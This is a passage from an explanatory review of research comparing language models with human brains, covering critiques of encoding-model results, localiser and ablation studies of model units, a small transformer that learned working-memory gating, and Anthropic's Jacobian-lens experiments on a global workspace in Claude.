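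| Features included | Share of trained GPT2-XL's success accounted for, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| Plus word senses | 86% | 93% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Most of the trained model's success thus overlaps with the success of features that use almost no context. The static vectors in the table used a version of the text with pronouns replaced by what they refer to, but older word vectors without this replacement did about as well.

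*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extended the analysis to 45 models. It summarised the simplest features as position and word rate (the number of words per scan or sentence). These accounted for over 98% of untrained GPT2-XL's predictive success on each of the three datasets from the 2021 study. For trained GPT2-XL, position and word rate plus static word vectors accounted for over 85% on the passages. Position alone accounted for over 80% on the ECoG recordings. On the stories, the trained model explained very little, and position and word rate accounted for nearly all of it. Adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved prediction in only 3.4% of the voxels in the passage dataset.

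Hadidi and colleagues also retested the main argument for shared computation, which is that models that predict words better also predict the brain better. Using contiguous splits and each model's best-performing setup, they found a significant link only when they included static word vectors, which predict both words and the brain poorly. The link disappeared among models that use context, so the argument fails on the data that first supported it.

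When two predictors overlap, the calculation shows how much they overlap but not which of them is responsible, so it doesn't establish that the simple features are what GPT2-XL and the brain have in common. In the ECoG recordings, for instance, activity rises over the course of a sentence, which the researchers who collected the data interpreted as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. A word's position predicts that rise, but a model that built up meaning in the same way would predict it too. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these possibilities.

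If static word vectors explain much of the match, the model and the brain may share a representation of word meanings, whereas a match explained by slow drift in the scanner signal would be an artefact. But the results undermine the idea that the match comes from processing words in context, which is the purpose of a transformer's layers. The evidence for shared word meanings is also weaker than it looks in this dataset, because position and word rate account for about 55% of what one set of static vectors explains.

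### How far the criticism reaches

The strongest reply is that these problems are specific to three unusual datasets. In *Open reviews* (2025), Nastase called the preprint of the follow-up study "unequivocally correct" about certain errors, but warned readers against dismissing the whole field because of them. Nastase checked other well-known studies and found that most, including the work by Caucheteux and King and the 2022 podcast study by Goldstein and colleagues, had held out continuous stretches of data. Hadidi and colleagues later reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets and found only one with shuffled splits.

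The three datasets are also small, and two of them use isolated sentences or short passages rather than natural stories. Nastase adds that the analysis covers only brain areas selected by a localiser, which compares responses to two kinds of input and picks out the areas that respond more to one of them. An area that responds strongly to every sentence will pass this test, but an encoding model needs an area whose response varies from sentence to sentence. Simple features might predict responses better in the selected areas than elsewhere.

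The link between word prediction and brain scores has also appeared in larger datasets, including Caucheteux and King's. The follow-up's preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, attributed the interesting connections on the three datasets "largely" to fragile methods and overlooked confounds. The published version says that the findings don't imply the whole field has failed, and that the evidence from other datasets is mixed but leans positive. It also warns that a large model may overfit small, noisy datasets, which would make simple features look better by comparison.

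Another reply is that a large network can't get high brain scores without knowledge of human language. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, gave the same sentences to models trained on text and to three transformers trained on protein sequences. The protein models scored at most 0.03, while the weakest text model in the comparison scored 0.23.

This rules out the idea that thousands of numbers in a regression are enough for prediction. But it doesn't favour shared computation over shared information, because a model trained on proteins has never learned what English words mean and so lacks the information too. Parra also used 243 sentences from the same passage dataset, without stating that the splits kept sentences from the same passage together. If they didn't, a text model could have predicted better by recognising a passage's topic, which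 a protein model could not do.

The result also does not contradict the finding about untrained networks. Feghhi and colleagues summed activations over all the tokens in a sentence, which can produce an offset that grows with length. Parra took the protein models' activations from a single summary token, where there is no reason to expect such an offset.

### The same story in three languages

Yang and colleagues tested the two interpretations on a larger dataset of natural speech. It contains fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers listening to *The Little Prince* in their own language. Each audiobook lasts over an hour and a half and is divided into nine parts. To avoid shuffled splits, the researchers fitted the regression on eight parts and tested it on the ninth, for each of 416 brain regions. Their main model was mBERT, a 12-layer transformer trained on many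 languages.

The model predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages, so the correspondence is robust. It is also weak, since the correlation between predicted and recorded activity never exceeded 0.038 when averaged over a large-scale brain network.

If the layers of a model corresponded to stages of processing in the brain, early layers should best predict activity in sensory areas, and later layers should best predict it in areas that combine information over longer stretches of text. Yang and colleagues found no such progression. For most pairs of layers, prediction scores didn't differ significantly in most regions. Early layers predicted best in part of the temporal lobe for Mandarin, in frontal regions for English and in occipital regions for French, which fits no known hierarchy of language processing. GPT-2 showed similarly small differences between layers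 in English. Mistral, a larger model, showed clearer differences, but only in some regions and without a simple progression.

The activations changed steadily from layer to layer, but the brain scores stayed stable. This suggests that the scores depend on information the layers preserve rather than on what each layer computes. This result is the study's best evidence for the shared-information view.

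The comparison with static word vectors also supports this view. FastText's vectors predicted brain activity as well as mBERT's last layer or better in all three languages. But the two models differ in their training, vocabulary and vector size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. A cleaner test in English compared mBERT's last layer with the model's own input, which doesn't yet include context. The last layer did better, explaining variance that the input didn't in 46 regions, while the input explained no extra variance in any region.

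So context does contribute something, although the 46 regions aren't specifically those that neuroscientists associate with context. The result also differs from the reanalysis by Hadidi and colleagues, in which static vectors consistently scored below models that use context. One possible reason, which Yang and colleagues mention, is that *The Little Prince* has simple sentences and a simple plot, so word meanings may be enough to predict much of the brain activity.

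They also tested whether the scores follow surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is given its context. They calculated it for each layer by applying mBERT's output step to that layer's activations. Average surprisal fell steadily through the layers and dropped sharply at the last. The paper describes the brain scores as U-shaped across layers but also refers to the middle layers' "superior predictive performance". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and a steady fall in surprisal matches neither. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, intrinsic dimension tracked the brain scores of a 13-billion-parameter model, but in mBERT it peaked at layer 10 and didn't match either description.

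An important limitation of the three-language study is that the researchers gave mBERT only the current sentence as context, about 15 words on average. Raugel and colleagues found that the order of layers matched the timing of brain responses much better with long contexts, and that the match was not significant in BERT. Given those findings, a flat result from a BERT-type model with short contexts is roughly what we would expect. fMRI is also too slow to show such an order in time. The study is good evidence against matching layers to brain regions by their fMRI scores, but it doesn't test the evidence from timing.

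### A stricter test, and what it can detect

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes a set of requirements, called L-PACT, that a model would have to meet before anyone claims more than correspondence. There are four gates:

1. *Predictive*: the model's activations must predict held-out brain data better than nuisance features do, and better than the best of several severe controls, such as random features or the model's own activations shifted in time.
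2. *Relational*: the pattern of the model's similarities to different recording sites must resemble the pattern of similarities among the sites themselves, again more closely than any control does.
3. *Mechanism-stripping*: removing a specific kind of information from the activations, such as surprisal, must harm the prediction of matching brain responses more than of others.
4. *Reliability-bounded*: the model's score must come close to the level of agreement between brain recordings.

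The relational gate tests how well a model reproduces the relations between brain regions, which an ordinary brain score leaves out. Höfling et al. (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, found that vision models with practically equal scores in a single region can differ sharply in how well they reproduce these relations.

Jia scores each of the four gates 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, scores survival of the severe controls and replication the same way, and multiplies the six values, so a single failure makes the product zero. The final analysis has 146 rows from three datasets of electrode and MEG recordings. Each row is a combination to which all the requirements apply. No row passed any gate, and Jia classifies all 146 as explained by controls.

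The 146 failed rows would be strong evidence against claims of shared computation if they were independent, but 134 of them come from one MEG dataset. Nearly all the relational comparisons also come from that dataset, in which only one run had suitable data. Passing the third gate required passing the first, the predictive gate. No row did, so all 4,320 comparisons at the third gate failed automatically. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

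A further doubt about the predictive gate is that only 35 of its 414 comparisons found a positive correlation between the model and the brain data, so most seem to have had little prediction for a control to explain. Other studies find small but reliable positive correlations, so their absence here could reflect the models, the recordings or the way the pipeline processed them. The label "explained by controls" doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

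Some controls may also be too strict for testing whether a model and the brain share a representation. One control swaps the labels of a model's layers, which is a sensible way to test whether a particular layer matters. But if neighbouring layers carry much the same information, as the three-language study suggests, the swapped version will predict the brain about as well as the real one, and the model will fail the test even though its information does predict brain activity. Jia acknowledges that severe controls can hide genuine effects of language.

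To check that the gates can be passed, Jia tested the procedure on simulated data with a known signal, and the data passed all four. In the Brain Treebank dataset, brain activity from one run passed the relational gate against another run on all nine summary measures. In the Podcast ECoG dataset, Jia compared different people with each other, and they passed on none of the nine. Such comparisons are difficult because surgeons place electrodes where each patient needs them, but the same difficulty affects any comparison with a model. When one person's brain activity fails the relational gate against another's, a language model's failure on the same recordings is very weak evidence that it computes differently from a brain.

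## Brain-style functional divisions found inside models

Some researchers think comparing how brains and models divide their work is more informative than comparing their activity. The human brain has largely separate networks for language, for demanding reasoning such as arithmetic, and for thinking about other people's beliefs. If a language model has similar parts, and damaging each one impairs the matching ability, then the model and the brain share a functional organisation. No encoding model could establish this. Researchers can look for such parts with experiments that neuroscientists already use on people.

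### Running a localiser on a language model

Neuroscientists locate a person's language network by comparing the brain's responses to sentences and to strings of non-words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the value of every unit. A unit here is one number in the output of one layer, so Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, has 131,072 units.

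They ranked the units with Welch's *t*-test, which compares the size of a unit's activations for the two kinds of input:

*t* = (*m*<sub>S</sub> − *m*<sub>N</sub>) / √(*s*<sub>S</sub>²/*n*<sub>S</sub> + *s*<sub>N</sub>²/*n*<sub>N</sub>)

Here *m* is the unit's average magnitude, *s* is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of inputs, for sentences (S) and non-words (N). Suppose a unit averages 2.0 on sentences and 1.4 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Then *t* is 0.6 / 0.091, or about 6.6. The units with the highest *t*, at most 1% of the total, count as the model's language network.

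Every network has a top 1%, so the ranking alone doesn't show that the model has a specialised part. To test for one, AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the language units (set them to zero) and measured how much worse the model became at language tasks. For comparison, they ablated an equal number of units drawn at random from the rest.

They found language units in 18 models and ablated them in ten. Removing only the top 0.125% of units, about 164 in a model the size of Llama 3 8B, clearly lowered performance on two grammar benchmarks and a broader test of language understanding. The effect size was 0.8 (roughly the drop in standard deviations), compared with 0.1 for random units. When they removed 1% of the units from a Mistral model and prompted it with "The quick brown fox", it produced "foxfool" and then repeated "fool". It still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when they removed random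 units instead.

Like the brain's language network, the language units responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words and to grammatical nonsense ("the bonter melivered the perlen"), and least to scrambled non-words. The two extremes are expected because the localiser selects units that prefer sentences to non-words, but this selection doesn't determine the responses to the two conditions in between. Random units showed a different pattern. The language units also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences, as the human network does. In an encoding model, small sets of language units predicted activity in the human language network better than random sets of the same size.

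AlKhamissi and colleagues write that this consistency "may suggest that computations, beyond representations, could be shared". But they also report that a model without its language units fails at every task because it can't process any question put to it in words, whereas people with damaged language areas often keep abilities such as arithmetic.

### Did the ablation remove a language network?

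*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) offers another explanation for the damage. A few units in a transformer have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding these values too coarsely can make a model break down. Setting such an outlier to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. If the localiser happened to select some outliers, ablating them would wreck the model's language even if they had no specific role in language.

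A large value alone doesn't give a unit a high *t*, because the formula divides by the unit's own variability. But a random sample of 1% will usually miss most of the outliers, so the random control can't rule out that explanation.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used the localiser to compare grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. When they ran it separately on two halves of the sentences for each phenomenon, the selected units overlapped by 63% to 95%. As a control, they used only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and the overlap fell to about 1%. A localiser that simply picked out outliers should have kept selecting the same units, so the outlier explanation is less likely, although the control tested a different contrast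 from the original one.

Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on new sentences by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. For the selected units, the drop ranged from 20.9 points in a Gemma model to 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between determiner and noun, shared many units, but phenomena involving quantifiers shared few even with one another, so the units didn't form a single grammar network.

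### Looking for reasoning and social units

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried the localisers for two other brain networks. The multiple demand network becomes more active as a task gets harder, so its localiser compares hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. The theory of mind network is active when people think about what others believe. Its localiser compares ten stories in which a character believes something false with ten in which a photograph or map is out of date. Both kinds of story involve a false representation, but only the first requires thinking about a mind.

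If a model had a reasoning network like the brain's, ablating its units should do the most damage on harder maths problems. Ablating a network for social understanding should do the most damage on questions about false beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues found the expected pattern for reasoning in three of ten models and for social understanding in four. They suggested that the other models might have been too small, since none had more than 13 billion parameters, or that one benchmark per ability might have been too few.

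An overlapping team tested both suggestions in a follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), and found less support for them. They used 11 language models and five that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters, and three benchmarks for each ability. Removing the selected units did no more damage than removing random units or the units with the lowest activation, and on one maths benchmark, removing the lowest-activation units did significantly more. On all three social benchmarks, removing the maths units hurt performance more than removing the social units did. So the localisers that find these two networks in people don't reliably find a counterpart in language models.

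### Finding the parts by their effect on the answer

A localiser finds units that respond to a contrast, but a unit can respond without affecting what the model does. Hanna and colleagues instead looked for circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections that is enough for the model to do a task even when every other connection carries activations from a different input. They found circuits for five tasks that test formal competence, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet", and compared them with circuits for functional tasks, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) links formal competence to the brain's language network, but explicitly does not claim a one-to-one correspondence between that network and language models.

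If models had a unified language network, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the functional ones. In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one, where 1 means identical circuits. However, formal circuits performed somewhat better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the two groups formed separate clusters on this measure. Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks may share mechanisms, but not a single region like the one in the brain.

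The strongest evidence for brain-like divisions comes from larger models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each of these four domains corresponds to a separate network in the human brain. Every question was paired with a version that had a different answer. For example, "Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel?" was paired with the same question using "lost" instead of "won". The study scored each neuron in the feed-forward layers by multiplying how much its activation differed between the two versions by how strongly a small change in that activation would affect the answer.

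For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of the neurons that supported the correct answer. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. The researchers then disrupted the neurons selected for one task while the model did a different one:

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Average drop on other tasks in that domain | Average drop on tasks in other domains |
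|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference was statistically significant in every domain except social reasoning.

The right-hand column is so low partly because of how Han and colleagues disrupted the neurons. They gave each selected neuron the value it would have had on the alternative version of the question. A neuron that tracks whether a noun is plural has much the same value whether Ali won or lost, so the swap barely changes it, even if the model can't read the sentence properly without that neuron. In one model, they also set the neurons to zero, which avoids this problem. Zeroing the language neurons lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 points elsewhere. This suggests the division is real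 in that model, but its effects are smaller than the main results suggest.

The language tasks were also quite similar. Three of the eight tested agreement between a determiner and a noun, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues had found that two versions of this task can share 86% of their units. The overlap also depends on the cutoff. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. The most important neurons seem to be specialised, while many of the less important ones are shared. This may partly explain the disagreement with Hanna and colleagues, whose circuits have to include nearly everything a task requires.

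The method used to select artificial neurons can greatly affect a comparison with the brain. Biological number neurons often respond most to one preferred number and less to numbers on either side. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ranked artificial neurons by their linear correlation with number and found only neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily. When they used a criterion that allowed for other response patterns, they found neurons with a preferred number in all 17 models they tested. With the first method alone, they would have missed this similarity to the brain.

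### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Brain damage can impair language in different ways. People with Broca's aphasia speak in halting fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes producing similar impairments by removing attention heads (the parallel components of an attention step) from models asked to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts from patients and healthy speakers, then searched for heads whose removal made the classifier detect a chosen type of aphasia in the model's output. They succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target.

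This result is less informative than one from an ordinary lesion study, because the researchers chose each lesion by its outcome. A search over many sets of heads might find one that produces Broca-like speech even if no part of the model does the job of the brain area damaged in patients. The sets for different types of aphasia also overlapped heavily. The researchers don't assume that models have counterparts of Broca's or Wernicke's area.

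Researchers also disagree about whether damaged models make the same errors as patients. According to the same paper, Roll and colleagues (2026) found that the models' errors don't resemble human aphasia. Yang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind the three-language study, reproduced the error profiles of individual patients naming pictures.

### A small transformer that learned to gate its memory

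In the studies so far, researchers asked which parts of a model do which job. A group at Brown University asked whether a model can also develop a particular mechanism that neuroscientists attribute to the brain. To use working memory, a person has to control what goes into it and what comes out. Michael Frank, one of the Brown researchers, helped develop a theory of how the brain does this. In the theory, clusters of neurons in the prefrontal cortex act as separate addresses, and circuits through the basal ganglia and thalamus open an input gate to store something at an address and an output gate to read it.

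In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a text version of a task used to study gating in people. The model must track two registers, each holding one symbol. Suppose register 0 holds A and register 1 holds B. For the input "store, register 0, C", the model must output whether C matches the symbol in register 0. The answer is "different", and C then replaces A. For "ignore, register 1, D", the answer is also "different", but register 1 still holds B. If the next input is "ignore, register 0, C", the answer is "same".

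Brown University's *Carney researchers show that large language models can reproduce mechanisms* calls the network "ChatGPT-like", but it had only two layers, with two attention heads in each, and no feed-forward steps. The model the researchers analysed answered every test question correctly.

In an attention step, each position in the text produces a key, which works like a label, and a query, which determines which labels to look for. The better a query matches a key, the more information flows from that position. Traylor and colleagues tested the keys and queries separately by replacing them with ones from a slightly different sequence:

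- They took the key of a stored item and replaced it with the key it would have had if the instruction had been "ignore". The model stopped attending to the item in every case, which they interpret as closing an input gate.
- They replaced the query for the current question with one that named the other register. The model then compared the current symbol with the contents of that register, which they interpret as output gating.

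These interventions are good evidence about how the transformer works. But Traylor and colleagues compared the transformer with theories and computer models of gating, not with brain recordings. The study therefore supports a resemblance to the brain only to the extent that the theory describes the brain correctly. According to Brown University's account, later work in humans and animals confirmed the theory.

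The transformer divides the work into operations similar to those in the theory, but its intermediate steps are different. In the theory, storing a new symbol replaces the old one, and an ignored symbol never enters memory. The transformer keeps every earlier symbol in its context, including the ignored ones, and its keys and queries only determine which of them it reads. It therefore has to pick out the most recent symbol stored in a register from all the earlier ones, which a memory that overwrites its contents doesn't need to do.

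### Does the division come from the task?

Selective damage can show that a part matters for a task in one particular system, though researchers who lesioned a microprocessor found that even this inference can be wrong. Such damage doesn't show that the system resembles a brain, since any system that does several jobs may end up with separate parts for them. Han and colleagues themselves cite an image-recognition network that split into one subnetwork for faces and another for objects when researchers trained it to recognise both. This concern is especially strong for the gating task, because its designers built it to require gating. In 2006, Frank compared several models on an earlier version of the task, and the only conventional network that could sometimes match the brain-like model had gates built in.

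Ellie Pavlick, who led the gating study with Frank, replies that a transformer could have solved the task in many other ways, so the result suggests that gating is somehow "natural". The study's data partly support this. Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more copies of the model from different random starting points. Five reached perfect accuracy, and three of these quickly reached perfect scores on both intervention tests. The other 15 answered at least 94% of the questions correctly, but many failed the tests, so they probably relied on something else. Gating seems to be the most reliable solution, but training on the task doesn't always produce it.

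Han and colleagues accept that the division comes from the task and argue that this makes it interesting. One explanation for the brain's specialised networks is that they save energy, since only a few neurons have to be active at a time. Nothing in a language model's training rewards it for using fewer neurons, yet it divides its work in a similar way. Han and colleagues suggest that both divide their work because of interference. A system that reasons about people and objects at the same time has to keep the two kinds of information apart, and learning about one shouldn't overwrite what it has learned about the other.

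This is a good argument for a shared functional organisation, at least at a coarse level. But if it is right, we should expect the same division in any capable system that faces these tasks, however each part works inside, so it doesn't favour a shared algorithm. The study also includes no brain recordings. Han and colleagues assigned the tasks to brain networks using neuroscientists' general knowledge of each network, and many of the tasks have never been tested in a scanner.

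Their account also predicts that models should have specialised parts only for abilities they have acquired. GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones, separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This result also makes it less likely that the divisions just reflect the wording of the questions. Weak abilities could explain some of the failures in the smaller models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested.

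They can't easily explain why the localisers also failed in models of 70 to 90 billion parameters. The method probably matters, because Han and colleagues found their divisions by calculating how each neuron affects the answer, which nobody can do for a human brain. Researchers can find the theory of mind network in a person using ten stories about false beliefs, but they can't reliably find a counterpart in a model with the same stories. So even if large models have a part for social reasoning, it doesn't respond to this test as the brain's network does.

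The uneven results therefore support a claim about language more than one about the organisation of the whole mind. They also make the language result more credible, because if the localiser had picked out a brain-like network for every ability, we might suspect that it would do so for any two sets of stimuli.

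## The experiments behind the claim that Claude has a global workspace

The gating study compared a tiny transformer with a theory of the brain. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic did the same with commercial language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with the much broader theory of a global workspace, the small shared store whose contents reach the brain's many specialised processors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains no brain recordings. Instead, Gurnee and colleagues took five properties that researchers commonly attribute to information people can consciously access, and tested whether one set of representations in Claude has them all:

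1. *Report*: the model can put the content into words when asked.
2. *Directed control*: an instruction can bring content in or keep it out.
3. *Internal reasoning*: unspoken intermediate steps pass through these representations.
4. *Flexible use*: many different operations can use the same content.
5. *Selectivity*: most routine processing doesn't depend on them.

They searched for representations with the first property, report, then checked for the rest. Any search for words a model is disposed to say should find something related to report, so the other four properties are better evidence for a workspace.

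### How the Jacobian lens works

Changing the activation *h* at one layer and token position by an amount *δ* affects the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at that position and at later ones. If *δ* is small enough, each shift is approximately *Jδ*, where *J* is a table of derivatives called the Jacobian. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in the *i*th number of the final vector per unit change in the *j*th number of *h*.

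Let *W* be the fixed matrix that turns the final vector into scores, and *u* its row for "spider". Leaving aside a normalisation step, the small change raises the score of "spider" by about

*u* · (*Jδ*) = (*J*ᵀ*u*) · *δ*

So *J*ᵀ*u* is the direction in which a small push raises the score of "spider" the most. Every token has one such direction at every layer.

A Jacobian from a single prompt would be misleading, because it mixes what a representation generally disposes the model to say with what the model is using it for at the time. Suppose the prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has. A push towards "spider" may then also raise the score of "8". But few other texts ask about spiders' legs, so the link to "8" should mostly disappear in an average over many texts, while the link to the word "spider" remains. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, therefore uses an average:

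*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final,*t′*</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> over prompts and all positions *t* and *t′* ≥ *t*

Here ℓ is the layer, *t* is the position of the change and *t′* is the same position or a later one. The average covers a thousand passages of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to the model's original training data. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this table and then apply the model's own last steps:

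lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub>*h*))

One table effectively replaces all the remaining layers. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and sorting them gives a ranked list of words. The normalisation rescales each dimension by a fixed amount and also has one step that depends on the input. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) makes explicit that this step divides every word's score by the same number, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

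*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an expectation over the model's future outputs. The activation makes words high on the list more likely, now or later. A high rank alone doesn't show that the model is using the concept for anything, so most of the experiments are interventions.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out the table and applies the model's last steps directly to an earlier layer. It relies on all layers using the same coordinates, and it works badly in early layers. *J-Space* (2026) compares the two methods on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26.

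Another alternative, the tuned lens, learns a table for each layer to best predict the model's final output. It therefore predicts the answer well but is bad at showing the steps before it. On a question that required the model to identify Mars and then name its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from about a third of the way through the network, while the J-lens showed "Mars" first.

### J-space and swapping two concepts

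There are more J-lens directions, one for each token in the vocabulary, than numbers in an activation, so almost any activation is some combination of these directions, usually in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the activations that can be made by adding non-negative amounts of a few directions, usually no more than 25. This makes J-space a union of cones, one for each choice of 25 directions. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in J-space, which they estimate with a search algorithm, and the rest of the activation is the remainder. J-space directions use the same numbers as the rest of the activation, so J-space isn't a separate place in the network.

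To exchange two concepts, the researchers work out how much of each direction an activation contains, swap the two amounts and leave the rest alone. For an example with invented numbers, suppose activations have three dimensions, the "spider" direction is (1, 0, 0), the "ant" direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (4.6, 0.8, 5). Only "ant" contributes to the second number, so the activation contains 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 unit of "ant". That unit also accounts for 0.6 of the first number, which leaves 4 units of "spider". After the swap there is 1 unit of "spider" and 4 of "ant":

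1 × (1, 0, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (3.4, 3.2, 5)

The third number stays at 5 because neither direction affects it. The method has to solve for both amounts together because the directions overlap. Multiplying the activation by the "ant" direction alone would give 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.4, although it contains only 1 unit of "ant". The general formula is

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

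where the columns of *V* are the two directions, *c* contains the two amounts and σ exchanges them. In most of the experiments, the researchers made the same swap at every token position and in a range of layers.

### Reporting a thought

In the simplest test, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high in the J-lens readout, and Claude answered "Soccer". When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. In another test, they told Claude that they might have injected a thought into its activations, and added the direction for "lightning" while Claude processed the question. Claude reported a thought about lightning without having said the word earlier in its reply. Across 100 concepts, it reported the injected one in most trials.

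Other representations of the same concept might work equally well, so they also built concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded Claude's activations for prompts of the form "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component of such a vector typically contained only 6–7% of its variance. They repeated the swaps in 14 categories, such as sports and countries, with every change scaled to the same size. A trial counted as successful if the new item reached the model's top five outputs. Swaps along pure J-lens directions succeeded in 88% of trials, swaps along the J-space component in 59%, and swaps along the remainder in 5%. When they prevented the new concept from re-entering J-space in later layers, the success rate for swaps along the remainder fell to zero.

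A small part of the representation thus controls what Claude reports. But the researchers chose the J-lens directions for their effect on words, so we would roughly expect these directions to affect its reports much more than the rest of the representation does.

### Holding a thought in mind

To test directed control, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange", although the output didn't mention fruit. When they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven" in successively later layers.

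The evidence for control is weaker than these examples suggest. In the fruit and arithmetic tasks, mentioning a concept put it in J-space nearly as often as telling Claude to focus on it, and telling Claude not to think about it made little difference. Telling Claude that the concept was irrelevant made it appear much less often than a bare mention did, in every model tested. The best evidence of control is therefore that Claude can keep a concept out of J-space when given some instructions but not others.

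J-space also responds to instructions differently from the rest of the activation. When the researchers showed Claude a piece of JavaScript and asked it to imagine that it was Python, "python" rose in the J-lens readout. The reading from a probe for Python code, with the probe's J-space component removed, hardly changed. Across four such tasks, the instruction shifted the readings from these probes by no more than about one standard deviation, while real examples, such as Python code, shifted them by three to six. An instruction can apparently add a label to J-space without changing how the model represents the text.

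### Unspoken steps in reasoning

When Claude completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the J-lens readout in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer, "8", mentions a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "night", swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed "coming fight" to "morning light", so Claude also chose a different word before the rhyme.

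Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 prompts that each require one unspoken step, and picked each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top output changed to the answer that fit the replacement in 70% of trials for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against a less interesting explanation, in which the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8", so swapping in "ant" might just add some "6". If that were why the swaps worked, both kinds should work in the same layers.

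They also built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. The J-space component typically explained 10–15% of the variance in these vectors. On 90 prompts, swapping this component gave the expected new answer in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the J-lens directions themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to pass through J-space. This is stronger evidence than the corresponding test of report, because the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that its directions are the ones used for intermediate steps.

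The arithmetic results are the most detailed. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the lens readout at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, in the last few layers. The researchers then changed each value using vectors made from average activations instead of the lens, and the changes worked at the same depths where the values had appeared in the readout.

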